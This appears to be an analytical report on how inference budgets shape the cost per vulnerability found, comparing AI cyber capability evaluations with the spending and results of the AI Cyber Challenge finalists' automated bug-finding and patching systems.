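# Inference budgets and cost per vulnerability: engineered AI cyber systems compared with model evaluations

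## What an inference budget is and how the cost of a vulnerability is counted

An inference budget is a limit on what a language model may use while it works on a task, set in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers bill for), calls to the model, hours or dollars. Evaluators who measure how well models find or exploit software flaws give every attempt the same budget to keep the tests affordable and comparable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, let its agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt in one set of cyber tests, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt. Engineering teams budget for finding flaws rather than measuring models. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), each finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for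 automated bug-finding systems, had $50,000 of model credits and $85,000 of cloud computing for about 143 hours of work.

An agent in an evaluation may run out of tokens before it finds a flaw, while a team with the same model might search the same program for days with a hundred agents working at once. We can infer quite a lot about the team's chances from the agent's failure if the model lacks a skill that no number of attempts can supply, but very little if the agent was partway to finding the flaw when its tokens ran out. To compare the two, we need to know what each side is counting. Here, a run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to stop, and a campaign is all the runs and machine time that go into searching one target or set of targets.

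### How a run uses up tokens

An agent is a model plus the software around it. That software, the scaffold, gives the model its tools, prompts and memory, and decides when to stop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt. The model replies with a final answer or with a request to use a tool, say to run a command and return the output. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. One such cycle is a turn; some evaluators write "step" or "iteration". (Bolin himself uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which may take hundreds of calls, so turn counts from different sources need checking before anybody compares them.)

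Long runs are expensive mainly because each call sends the whole history again. In a hypothetical run where every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. The input over n turns totals 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, which is 10.1 million for 100 turns, although the history itself never exceeds 200,000. Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples its input tokens, so 200 turns use 40.2 million.

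Caching removes most of this cost. The provider keeps the computation for a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $5 per million ordinary input tokens, $6.25 for writing to the cache, $0.50 for reading from it and $25 for output. If the model writes 500 tokens per turn in the invented run, 100 turns cost $51.75 without caching. With caching, the same number of tokens costs $7.45, about a seventh as much: $4.95 for 9.9 million cache reads, $1.25 for 200,000 cache writes and $1.25 for 50,000 output tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 costs twice as much for ordinary input and for output, but only $0.25 per million for cache reads, so the same run comes to $7.48. One therefore can't estimate the bill well from the token count and headline price without knowing how much of the input came from the cache.

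The discount also depends on how soon each request follows the last. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If an agent waits ten minutes for a program to compile, its operator pays to write the agent's whole history to the cache again, unless the operator has chosen the one-hour cache, for which writing costs twice the base input price. AISI's *Model Concurrency* warns that when many runs share a few connections, each can wait so long between calls that the cache expires, which makes every request more expensive. A large parallel campaign can therefore cost more per token than a small test of the same model.

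A run's history cannot outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. Compaction gets around this limit by replacing earlier parts of the run with a summary. In Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, compaction starts by default when the input reaches 90% of the window. AISI's *Compaction* also describes cruder variants that delete old tool results or drop the oldest messages. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set the trigger at 130,000 tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The invented run would reach that trigger on turn 65 and continue from a short summary, so its token count would stop growing with the square of its length. However, the model loses access to anything the summary leaves out.

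### Why the limits bite at different moments

The invented run would stop at turn 100 under a cap of 10 million tokens and at turn 50 under a cap of 50 turns. With a $20 cap, it would reach turn 177 if caching works and no compaction occurs. A one-hour limit would allow 120 turns if each takes thirty seconds, but only twelve if each includes a five-minute build.

AISI's *Setting Limits*, the manual for these controls in Inspect, shows that what a budget allows depends heavily on its settings. By default, a token limit in Inspect counts all tokens, including cached ones, so runs with long histories reach it sooner. The evaluator can instead count only output, or a mixture such as a tenth of the input plus all the output. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) similarly counts each input token as 0.17 of an output token, the ratio of input to output prices for GPT-5.4 Mini. Time limits can count either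 clock time or working time, which excludes waits such as retries after the provider has refused a request for exceeding its rate limit. Limits may also be enforced loosely. In *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, the agent loop checks the budget only between calls, so one long call can overshoot it.

To convert limits on turns or hours into tokens, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens an agent had used in their own runs when a published limit would have stopped it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens. These rates may not hold for other tasks or models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that tool use varied widely between models on Cybench, a set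 of 39 capture-the-flag tasks (self-contained security exercises that an agent solves by recovering a hidden string). GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 tool calls per attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash about 145, though their costs per solved challenge were similar, at $1.16 and $1.45. A limit of 50 calls would hardly affect GPT-5.5 but would severely restrict DeepSeek v4 Flash, which was still solving new challenges after 800 calls.

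When a run hits a limit, Inspect scores it as it stands, which nearly always means a failure. The model may have needed a larger budget, or it may have been unable to solve the task anyway. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model had reached its 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and another in only 19%. Simulating different limits on the recorded runs showed that even much larger ones would have brought the first model only a negligible gain, so most of the runs that were cut short would probably have failed anyway.

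A model's time horizon is a popular summary of its ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Because the success rate depends on the inference budget, the time horizon does too, and AISI warns that too small a budget will make the horizon too short.

### Flags, ranges and proofs

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent passes if it submits the right string and fails otherwise. A cyber range is a larger test, in which the agent must complete a long chain of steps on a simulated network. *RangeFactory* (2026) reserves the term "multi-hop" for ranges where the attacker must use footholds from earlier break-ins to reach targets in separate parts of the network. Ranges allow partial credit. For example, AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, and evaluators can report how many the agent completed.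 Both kinds of test are designed to have a solution.

Real software comes with no such guarantee. A team looking for bugs in it needs a proof of vulnerability, an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that in the AI Cyber Challenge, the input had to trigger the flaw through a given harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. The traditional way to find such inputs is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A cyber reasoning system combines fuzzing and other conventional analysis tools with language models to find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang and colleagues describe how the fuzzer passes promising inputs to the model and uses the model's attempts, even the failed ones, as starting points. Much of the search therefore runs on ordinary processors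 and uses no tokens, so the model bill alone understates what such a system costs.

Counting proofs can overstate the number of vulnerabilities, because two crashing inputs may trigger the same flaw. All seven finalist systems in the competition had some way to remove duplicates before submitting.

### One long run or many

A team can use its budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on many independent runs. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write verified programs, treats these as two settings: the maximum number of turns per attempt and the number of attempts. It finds that the trade-off between them shifts with the total budget.

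For parallel spending the arithmetic is short. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, a team needs 1/p runs on average to get one success, so

expected cost per success = c / p

If a run costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, the expected cost per success is $2 / 0.05 = $40. Evaluators can calculate this from finished tests by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes, a measure that AISI credits to the security company Irregular. Raising the cap on each run changes both the cost per run (c) and the success rate (p), so the cost per success can rise or fall.

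The second formula gives the chance of at least one success in k independent runs:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The team finds nothing only if all k runs fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Twenty of the $2 runs cost $40 and yield at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A team that budgets exactly the expected cost will therefore fail more than a third of the time. For a 95% chance of success, it needs 59 runs, which cost $118.

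All this assumes that every run has the same success probability p and that runs are independent. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts across twenty targets might have a 5% chance on each, in which case twenty runs on a randomly chosen target have a 64% chance of at least one success. But it might instead always succeed on one target and never on the other nineteen. Twenty runs on a randomly chosen target would then have only a 5% chance of success, and no budget would be enough for the nineteen. McFadyen and colleagues therefore looked at tasks one by one, and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs solved it, so that a single lucky run was not enough.

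Agents that share what they learn are no longer independent either, usually by design. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), four scaffolds attempted 33 capture-the-flag tasks in parallel without communicating. Together they solved 17, the same number as in separate campaigns, but in 24 hours of clock time instead of 91.5. When the four could read and write a shared file of notes, they solved five additional tasks and failed one they had solved before. The results for two tasks had already changed by chance between the first two arrangements, so some of that gain may be luck.

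The formula also doesn't account for splitting a fixed budget across runs. If a team divides the budget among ten runs, each run has a tenth of the tokens and very likely a lower p, which the team must measure again.

### What goes into the price of a vulnerability

A hypothetical campaign consists of 1,000 runs at $2 each. Fifty runs produce a proof of vulnerability, and after removing duplicates the team has ten distinct flaws. The team also spends $3,000 on machines for fuzzing, $5,000 on experts who check the findings, and $200,000 on building the system.

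| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $2,000 / 1,000 runs | $2 |
| Cost per success | $2,000 / 50 proofs | $40 |
| Cost per vulnerability, model only | $2,000 / 10 flaws | $200 |
| The same, with machine time | $5,000 / 10 flaws | $500 |
| The same, with human labour too | $10,000 / 10 flaws | $1,000 |
| The same, with development too | $210,000 / 10 flaws | $21,000 |

All of these figures are correct. For a team that already owns the system and is deciding whether to search one more program, the relevant figure is $1,000. For a team starting from nothing, the cost is $21,000, which drops to $3,000 if the system completes ten equally successful campaigns. But comparing the $40 from an evaluation with the $1,000 from an engineering team doesn't show that the evaluation found a cheaper method.

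Published figures differ in these ways. Kassianik and colleagues count the price of model tokens on Cybench, treat command-line and Python tools as free, and leave out infrastructure, storage and analysts' time. They attempted each of the 39 challenges three times. For GPT-5.5, they divide $42.47 by 36.7, the average number of challenges solved in one pass, to get $1.16. But the $42.47 seems to cover all three passes, because if the totals covered only one, Claude Opus 4.8's $94.58 would average $2.43 per challenge, above the $2.10 cap. Dividing GPT-5.5's total by its roughly 110 successful attempts gives about $0.39 per success.

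Cost per competition point is an even less direct measure of the cost of a vulnerability. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) reports that in the AI Cyber Challenge, proving a vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, with both values falling to half as the deadline approached. Before an adjustment for accuracy, a team that proved and patched a vulnerability immediately earned 8 points, while a team that spent the same money on the same work at the last minute earned 4, so its cost per point was twice as high.

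## What the AI Cyber Challenge finalists spent and found

The AI Cyber Challenge is an unusually complete source on the cost of running bug-finding systems because its organisers recorded what every finalist spent. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran the competition with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. The scored final round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted 143 hours. Seven systems working without human help together used about $356,000 worth of models and cloud computing and found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. DARPA announced the results on 8 August.

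### Targets, time limits and budgets

The targets were versions of real open-source programs, which the organisers called challenge projects. Zhang and colleagues count 53 of them. The organisers left five out of the scoring because they came without a harness. The other 48 came from 24 code repositories, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Forty of the planted vulnerabilities were in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data.

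In 16 of the scored challenges, teams had 12 hours to search a whole code base. In the other 32, they had six hours to find flaws introduced by a particular change to the code. The changes with planted flaws were only 163 to 1,407 lines long, which narrowed the search considerably. Eight challenges contained no planted flaws and tested only whether systems could find previously unknown ones. Up to eight challenges could run at once, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report of the winning team, Team Atlanta.

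Each team had $50,000 of model credits and $85,000 of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or about $2,500 for each of the 53 challenges if split evenly. Teams could divide the money as they liked and move what they saved on one target to another.

Before the scored round began, each team had $390,000 of computing and model credits, almost three times the budget of the final. Kim and colleagues report that each had $100,000 of Azure computing and $150,000 of model credits for development, and could exceed the model credits at its own expense. Three unscored practice rounds between April and June came with another $90,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits per team. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second, adds that each finalist received $2 million to fund a year of refining its system. If Team Atlanta spent all of that on development, it would add about $46,500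 to the cost of each of the 43 vulnerabilities the team proved in the final.

### How the scoring affected spending

Besides the points for proofs (up to 2) and patches (up to 6), teams could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a bug report that the organisers sent out was true. They could also submit bundles, which link a proof, a patch and a report that concern the same flaw, for up to 7 points. Bundles followed a rule of their own, but for everything else this formula set the loss of value towards the deadline:

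points = weight × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × length of the window))

If a system submits a proof three hours into a 12-hour window, nine hours remain, so the multiplier is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and the proof earns 1.75 points. A working patch submitted at the same time earns 5.25. Correctly bundling the two adds half their sum, 3.5, for a total of 10.5. An incorrect bundle subtracts points instead.

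The organisers then multiplied a team's total on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. A team with r = 0.9 lost 0.01% of its total, one with r = 0.5 lost about 6%, and one with r = 0.4 lost 13%. Duplicate proofs counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Theori, a company with teams in the US and South Korea, lost 16.3 points because of inaccurate submissions and would otherwise have finished second.

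These formulas don't take spending into account. A team gained nothing by leaving credits unused, so a small bill doesn't show that its system stopped at a sensible point. The formulas did give more points for submissions made earlier in each window, and most teams made most of their submissions in the first quarter. We therefore can't infer much from the final about what another week on the same programs would have yielded.

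### What each team spent

The table below combines spending from Kim and colleagues and Trail of Bits with the final scores.

| Team | Models | Cloud | Total | Score | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | 392.8 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | 219.4 | $181 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | 210.7 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 | $490 |
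| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $39,800 | 105.0 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $631 | $7,100 | $7,800 | 9.6 | $813 |

The costs per point come from Trail of Bits, except for Lacrosse's. Trail of Bits gives Lacrosse's total as $7,200, or $751 per point, but its own entries for Lacrosse's models and computing add up to more than $7,700, so the total looks like an addition error. Kim et al. and Zhang et al. both give $7,800, which is consistent with those entries, allowing for rounding, and works out to $813 per point.

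Team Atlanta used 59% of its model credits and 87% of its cloud budget. Trail of Bits used 42% and 22%. Among the other five teams, Fuzzing Brain used 24% of its model credits, Theori 23%, Shellphish 6%, 42-b3yond-6ug 2% and Lacrosse 1%. Together, the finalists spent about $79,000 of the $350,000 available for models.

The $50,000 limit on model spending therefore stopped no system, although smaller limits that teams set for single challenges or components may have done so. Some systems stopped working partway through the round, Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly, and 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing. Even Team Atlanta, whose design requirements included using both budgets in full, left $20,600 of credits unspent.

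Kim and colleagues see "clear correlations between resource investment and performance" in these figures. That is nearly right for model spending, since the teams rank in the same order by model spending as by score, except that Fuzzing Brain and Theori swap places. Total spending matches the scores much less closely. Fuzzing Brain spent the second most overall and came fourth, while Theori spent the second least and came third.

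Even the close match between model spending and score is weak evidence that more model use wins more points. There were only seven teams, and a system that crashes stops spending and scoring at the same moment, which would produce a correlation even if the spending didn't help. Every team also relied on language models to write patches, which earned up to three times as many points as proofs. The correlation mostly disappears if we count only proved vulnerabilities. The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 with $1,100 of model use, while Trail of Bits proved 28 with $21,100.

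Anthropic received about 70% of the model spending and OpenAI about 25%. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list OpenAI models as the three that Team Atlanta used most, yet the team paid Anthropic $20,000 and OpenAI $6,600. The slides give no measure for "most used", and a ranking by number of calls could easily differ from one by cost.

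The token counts are harder to use than the dollar figures. Kim and colleagues list 4.09 billion input and 642 million output tokens for Team Atlanta, and 12.83 billion input tokens, more than three times as many, for Trail of Bits. Dividing each team's LLM spending by its total tokens gives about $6 per million tokens for Team Atlanta, $1.60 for Trail of Bits, $0.60 for Shellphish and $24 for Fuzzing Brain. Teams chose models at different prices and may have benefited differently from caching, but gaps in the records may also explain part of this fortyfold range. Zhang and colleagues treat the token data in the organisers' logs as a lower bound because the logs were incomplete.

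Subject to that caution, Team Atlanta used at least 110 million tokens for each vulnerability it proved, Trail of Bits about 470 million, Theori about 65 million and 42-b3yond-6ug about 4 million. These counts include tokens used for patches and all the systems' other work.

### What a proof of vulnerability cost

Dividing each team's spending by its number of accurate proofs gives a closer measure of the cost of finding a flaw than cost per point does. Zhang and colleagues report how many distinct proofs counted for each team and what percentage were accurate. Trail of Bits had 31, of which 28 (90.3%) were accurate. The costs in the next table are calculated from these published figures.

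| Team | Accurate proofs | Model spending per proof | Total spending per proof | Accurate patches | Total spending per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | $684 | $2,402 | 31 | $3,332 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | $754 | $1,414 | 19 | $2,084 |
| Theori | 34 | $338 | $935 | 20 | $1,590 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | $436 | $2,693 | 14 | $5,386 |
| Shellphish | 28 | $104 | $2,064 | 11 | $5,255 |
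| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | $27 | $971 | 3 | $13,267 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | $631 | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |

The finalists differed mainly in how they split their spending between model calls and cloud computing. For each vulnerability it proved, 42-b3yond-6ug spent 1/28 as much as Trail of Bits on model calls but only about a third less in total, because 97% of its money went to cloud computing. Excluding Lacrosse, whose system was largely inactive after the early phases, total spending per proven vulnerability ranged from $935 to $2,693, a factor of less than three.

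The ranking also changes with the measure. 42-b3yond-6ug ranks second on total spending per proof but fourth on cost per point, because a fault in how it submitted patches left it with three accurate patches. Team Atlanta ranks third on cost per point and fifth on cost per proof. Only about 80 of its 393 points came from proofs, and more than 300 came from patches and bundles. Theori ranks first on all three measures of total spending. This agrees with DARPA's decision to give it an award for the lowest spending per vulnerability patched.

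All of these figures overstate the cost of finding flaws alone, because the same budget also paid for writing patches, judging reports and keeping the systems running. The table assigns the full amount to the proofs and again to the patches, so the two columns can't be added together. Team Atlanta had planned to give about 74% of its model credits to finding bugs and 25% to writing patches. If its actual spending followed that plan, its model cost per proof falls from $684 to about $508. The actual split may have been different, since the team used only 59% of its credits.

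The figure for 42-b3yond-6ug is probably the closest to the cost of discovery alone. Its model spending totaled $1,100, so patching can't have cost more than that, plus some cloud time to build and test the patches.

The cost per vulnerability depends on which proofs are counted. Team Atlanta's logs from the final contain 1,003 proofs, of which 118 passed verification. Dividing the team's total spending by those 118 gives $875 per proof. Kim and colleagues caution that the logs are incomplete and that the organisers may later have classed some of these proofs as duplicates or rejected them on manual review, so the official count of 43 is a better basis for a cost per vulnerability.

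Together, the seven teams produced 203 accurate proofs at an average total cost of $1,751 per proof. Many of these proofs concern the same flaws, because the teams searched the same programs without seeing each other's results. The average cost was about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted vulnerabilities that their systems found.

Team Atlanta, the winner, proved at most 43 planted vulnerabilities, so the other six systems found at least 11 that it missed. Those six spent $252,200, or up to about $22,900 for each additional vulnerability, roughly ten times Team Atlanta's own average. This figure depends on which system is counted first. If we started with Theori, which proved 34 vulnerabilities for $31,800, the other systems would add more. A buyer who could choose among the systems would also leave out those that added least.

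### DARPA's figure of $152

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives a much lower number, "an average cost per competition task of about $152". It compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The figure also appears in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Carney's slides label it "cost per task success" instead and specify that a success is a proof, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle. None of the three sources shows how the figure was calculated.

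DARPA's $152 figure does not match the published totals. Carney puts total spending at $359,000, and dividing that by $152 implies about 2,360 successes. The seven teams had only 590 submissions that counted (241 proofs, 202 patches, 48 report assessments and 99 bundles), and about 430 of these were accurate. Spending was therefore $608 per counted submission, about four times DARPA's figure, or about $835 per accurate one, about 5.5 times the figure.

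Model spending alone gives a closer result. Carney puts it at $82,000, enough for about 540 successes at $152 each. That is between the number of accurate submissions and the number that counted, so DARPA may have calculated the $152 by dividing model spending by a preliminary count. If so, the $152 leaves out more than three quarters of what the systems cost to run.

Alternatively, DARPA may have used total spending and counted duplicates as successes. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability, so a count of 2,360 is possible. Without the agency's definition, we can't tell which of these explanations is right, so $152 is not a reliable price per vulnerability.

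(Theori's cost per competition point happens to be $151. Points and task successes are different units, so the resemblance is presumably a coincidence.)

Carney's total for model spending, $82,000, is also about $3,000 more than the sum of the seven teams' model bills, $78,800, though the cloud totals agree at about $277,000. The reason for the difference is unclear, and it is too small to make the $152 figure correct.

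Bug bounties are also an imperfect comparison because they normally pay for reports of flaws in real software that its maintainers did not know about. A success in the competition could be a correct verdict on someone else's report, worth at most one point, or proof of a flaw that the organisers had planted a few weeks earlier and that was reachable through a ready-made harness. The average of $1,751 per accurate proof is fairer to compare with a bounty, but it still excludes the cost of the engineers who built the systems, whereas a bounty has to cover the researcher's own time.

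### How many vulnerabilities there were

On the day of the announcement, DARPA said that the systems had found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 61%. Carney's slides and CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* give the same percentages. DARPA's statement now gives 86% and 68% because, according to an editor's note, the organisers corrected the number of planted vulnerabilities from 70 to 63. The number found remained 54, and the number patched remained 43.

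The corrected statement also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patches are 68% of all 63 planted vulnerabilities and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

Kim and colleagues still use the old total of 70 flaws and credit Team Atlanta with 43, or 61%. If all 43 were planted, its share of the new total of 63 would be 68%. However, in searches of a whole code base, the rules also gave points for flaws that the organisers had not planted, and the published counts of accurate proofs do not separate these from the planted ones.

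The counts of unplanted flaws also differ. In August 2025 DARPA reported 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. The maintainers of one affected program had found and fixed the same flaw at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the full competition database, count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. The slides describe the early count as provisional until the maintainers had been informed, so later review may account for the increase, though neither source gives this explanation. The 25 range from buffer overflows to memory leaks and programs that run out of memory, so the total also seems to depend on what one counts as a vulnerability.

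If we charged the whole $356,000 to the unplanted flaws, each would cost about $14,200 using the count of 25, or $19,800 using the count of 18. These estimates are too harsh, because the systems spent most of their effort on programs with planted flaws and stopped after six or twelve hours. Still, the cost per vulnerability can depend heavily on how many flaws the code contains. Ordinary software has no planted flaws to provide easy findings, so a team searching it may well pay more per finding even if its system works equally well.

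DARPA also compares the final with the semifinal of August 2024, in which the systems found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities, or 37%. Over the next year, the teams rebuilt their systems, AI companies released better models, and the organisers changed the targets and the rules, so the rise to 86% did not come from larger budgets alone.

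## How the competition systems used their budgets

Team Atlanta spent the most and won, but its reliability probably mattered more than its spending. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, kept scoring through all seven phases of the final. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but gained almost nothing after the third and fourth phases respectively. Both still had most of their model credits, so a larger budget would not have prevented this.

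### From a suspected flaw to a tested patch

Most finalists searched for flaws in two ways at once. One starts with language models reading the code. Five teams built agents that combined models with static analysis, which examines code without running it, to pick out suspicious places. This can produce thousands of candidates, and pursuing each one uses tokens, so the systems filtered them first. Theori's system measured confidence using the probabilities that a model assigned to its own answers, which took little compute. Shellphish and Lacrosse took weighted votes among several tools and models.

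Another agent then tries to write an input that triggers the suspected flaw. It can read the source code and, in most systems, the chain of function calls that leads to the suspect code or the logs of earlier attempts. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish split this job, using one agent to look for an input that reaches the suspect code and another to modify that input so that the code fails.

Every team also ran many fuzzers in parallel. A fuzzer needs starting inputs, called seeds, and six teams had models write them, mostly as short Python programs that generate inputs. If a fuzzer gets stuck at a check that random changes can't pass, a model can read the check and write a seed that passes it. This uses few tokens, because the fuzzer can vary a single good seed for hours without using any more. Five teams also passed their agents' attempts on to the fuzzers.

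Once a system has a proof of vulnerability, a model proposes a patch. The system then rebuilds the program and checks that the input that triggered the vulnerability no longer does. Six of the seven systems also run the program's own tests. If a check fails, the model tries again with the error in its prompt.

Time can limit this loop more than money does. Team Atlanta reports that it limited the number of patching agents because testing one patch for nginx, a web server, takes more than ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in Wireshark, a network analysis program, that one of Team Atlanta's agents could fix in the laboratory. In the final, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability to keep up with dozens of simultaneous challenges, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

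### How much ran at once

Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of cloud storage, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project to make the competition systems usable outside the competition. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* explains how the system grew with its workload. For each new challenge, a manager program on a separate machine built the target and assigned it a share of the cloud and model budgets. The manager then started two bug-finding modules, one that handled both C and Java (Atlantis-Multilang) and one that specialised in one of the two. The Multilang and Java modules used separate machines for each harness, sized by the challenge's share of the cloud budget. The C module used a fixed pool of up to 15 machines. The manager also gave each module its own access key for the models, which enforced the module's spending limit.

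Team Atlanta planned to give Multilang $18,562.50 in model credits and the C and Java modules the same amount combined. Multilang produced 73% of the team's submitted proofs, the C module 15% and the Java module 12%. If actual spending followed the plan, Multilang produced about 2.7 times as many proofs per dollar of model use as the other two modules combined. The advantage may have been smaller, because the system submitted only the first proof of each flaw, and another module might have found the same flaw a little later.

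Zhang and colleagues count eight patching agents in Atlantis, six that Team Atlanta built plus the open-source coding agents Aider and SWE-Agent. The team mentions six in its own account. Atlantis stopped work on a flaw as soon as any agent had a valid patch, whereas Shellphish's system kept all its candidate patches and chose among them later.

Fuzzing Brain's system had 23 strategies, each a separate Python script. Twelve were for searching whole code bases, eight for code changes, two for bug reports and one for programs without a harness. Figures for how many agents ran at once are mostly second-hand. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a "best guess" based on interviews with the teams before the results were known, puts Fuzzing Brain at thousands of concurrent agents, Lacrosse at 300 to 500 fuzzing agents and Trail of Bits itself at a similar number. It gives no number for Theori, Shellphish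 or 42-b3yond-6ug. Zhang and colleagues count 53 components in Shellphish's system and 16 configurations of 42-b3yond-6ug's patching agent, but these counts, like Fuzzing Brain's 23 strategies, don't measure how many agents ran at once.

Even where agent counts exist, they are a poor guide to spending. Fuzzing uses no tokens, so 500 fuzzing agents could easily use fewer tokens than a handful of agents that write patches. Fuzzing Brain had thousands of agents but spent much less on models than Trail of Bits, even though Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models.

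Model costs can rise quickly without limits. Chin and colleagues, citing Theori's published system, warn that a single system can spend more than $1,000 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, the $50,000 allowance would have lasted for 50 of the 143 hours. Every team therefore built its own software to track and limit model costs.

### Systems led by models and systems led by fuzzing

Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug took nearly opposite approaches. Theori's system started with suspected flaws identified by static analysis. Models judged which were real, and agents then wrote the triggering inputs and the patches. The system could also patch a suspected flaw without proving it first. 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws through fuzzing and conventional program analysis. It used models to write patches, but before that stage used them only in supporting roles, such as writing seeds.

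The two systems cost almost the same per accurate proof, but Theori earned more points for proofs in Java code (31.6 to 21.1), while 42-b3yond-6ug earned more for proofs in C code (49.1 to 22.7). Models may be worth paying for in Java and fuzzing may be enough in C, but these scores are not enough to establish either.

The Java half of that conclusion has better support. Zhang and colleagues list 22 of the 23 planted Java flaws as released in the first two phases, when both systems were running. The C comparison is much less fair. Wireshark contained 12 of the 40 planted C flaws, most of them easy for a fuzzer to find, and the organisers released them from the third phase onwards. Theori's system was having problems by then, so its low C score may be due more to the breakdown than to the design.

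### How much plain tools could do in the laboratory

After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested simple techniques on all 63 planted vulnerabilities to learn which ones a finalist should have been able to handle. To find flaws, they used a parallel fuzzer with no language model. It ran on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness, and they repeated the whole test three times. To patch flaws, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent taken from Atlantis that searches the code and writes a patch. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been available to the competitors. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability and could produce up to three patches per run. A vulnerability counted as solved if any of the three runs solved it.

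| Technique | Result | Cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel fuzzer | 34 of 63 found | 8,906 CPU hours | 262 CPU hours |
| Claude Code | 33 of 63 patched | $119.53 | $3.62 |
| MultiRetrieval | 31 of 63 patched | $221.69 | $7.15 |

The last column is calculated from the others. At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, all the fuzzing would cost about $445, or $13 per vulnerability found, compared with the finalists' average of $1,751 per accurate proof. If Team Atlanta spent a quarter of its model bill on patches, as it had planned, each accurate patch cost about $235 in model use, about 65 times as much as each of Claude Code's.

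These comparisons make the finalists look far more wasteful than they were. The laboratory fuzzer ran only on harnesses through which a planted flaw was reachable, and it stopped as soon as it had found every planted flaw there. A competing system wasn't told which harnesses those were. The 48 scored challenges had roughly 780 harnesses between them, assuming that every version of a program had as many as Zhang and colleagues list for that program. Running the fuzzer on each harness for six hours on 16 cores would take about 75,000 CPU hours, around 25 times as much as an average run of the laboratory test. That would cost only about $3,700 at the assumed price, less than any finalist's cloud bill, but the finalists also had to pay for building the programs, running their other analysis tools and testing patches.

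The patching agents had an even bigger advantage. They received a working proof of vulnerability and a crash report for every flaw, so the hardest and most expensive part was already done. They also worked on one flaw at a time, without sharing machines with other challenges or having to sort out duplicates.

Experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The review took one person-week per agent. The table excludes this labor, which would have cost far more than the model calls. A competing system has no experts to consult and loses points for wrong patches.

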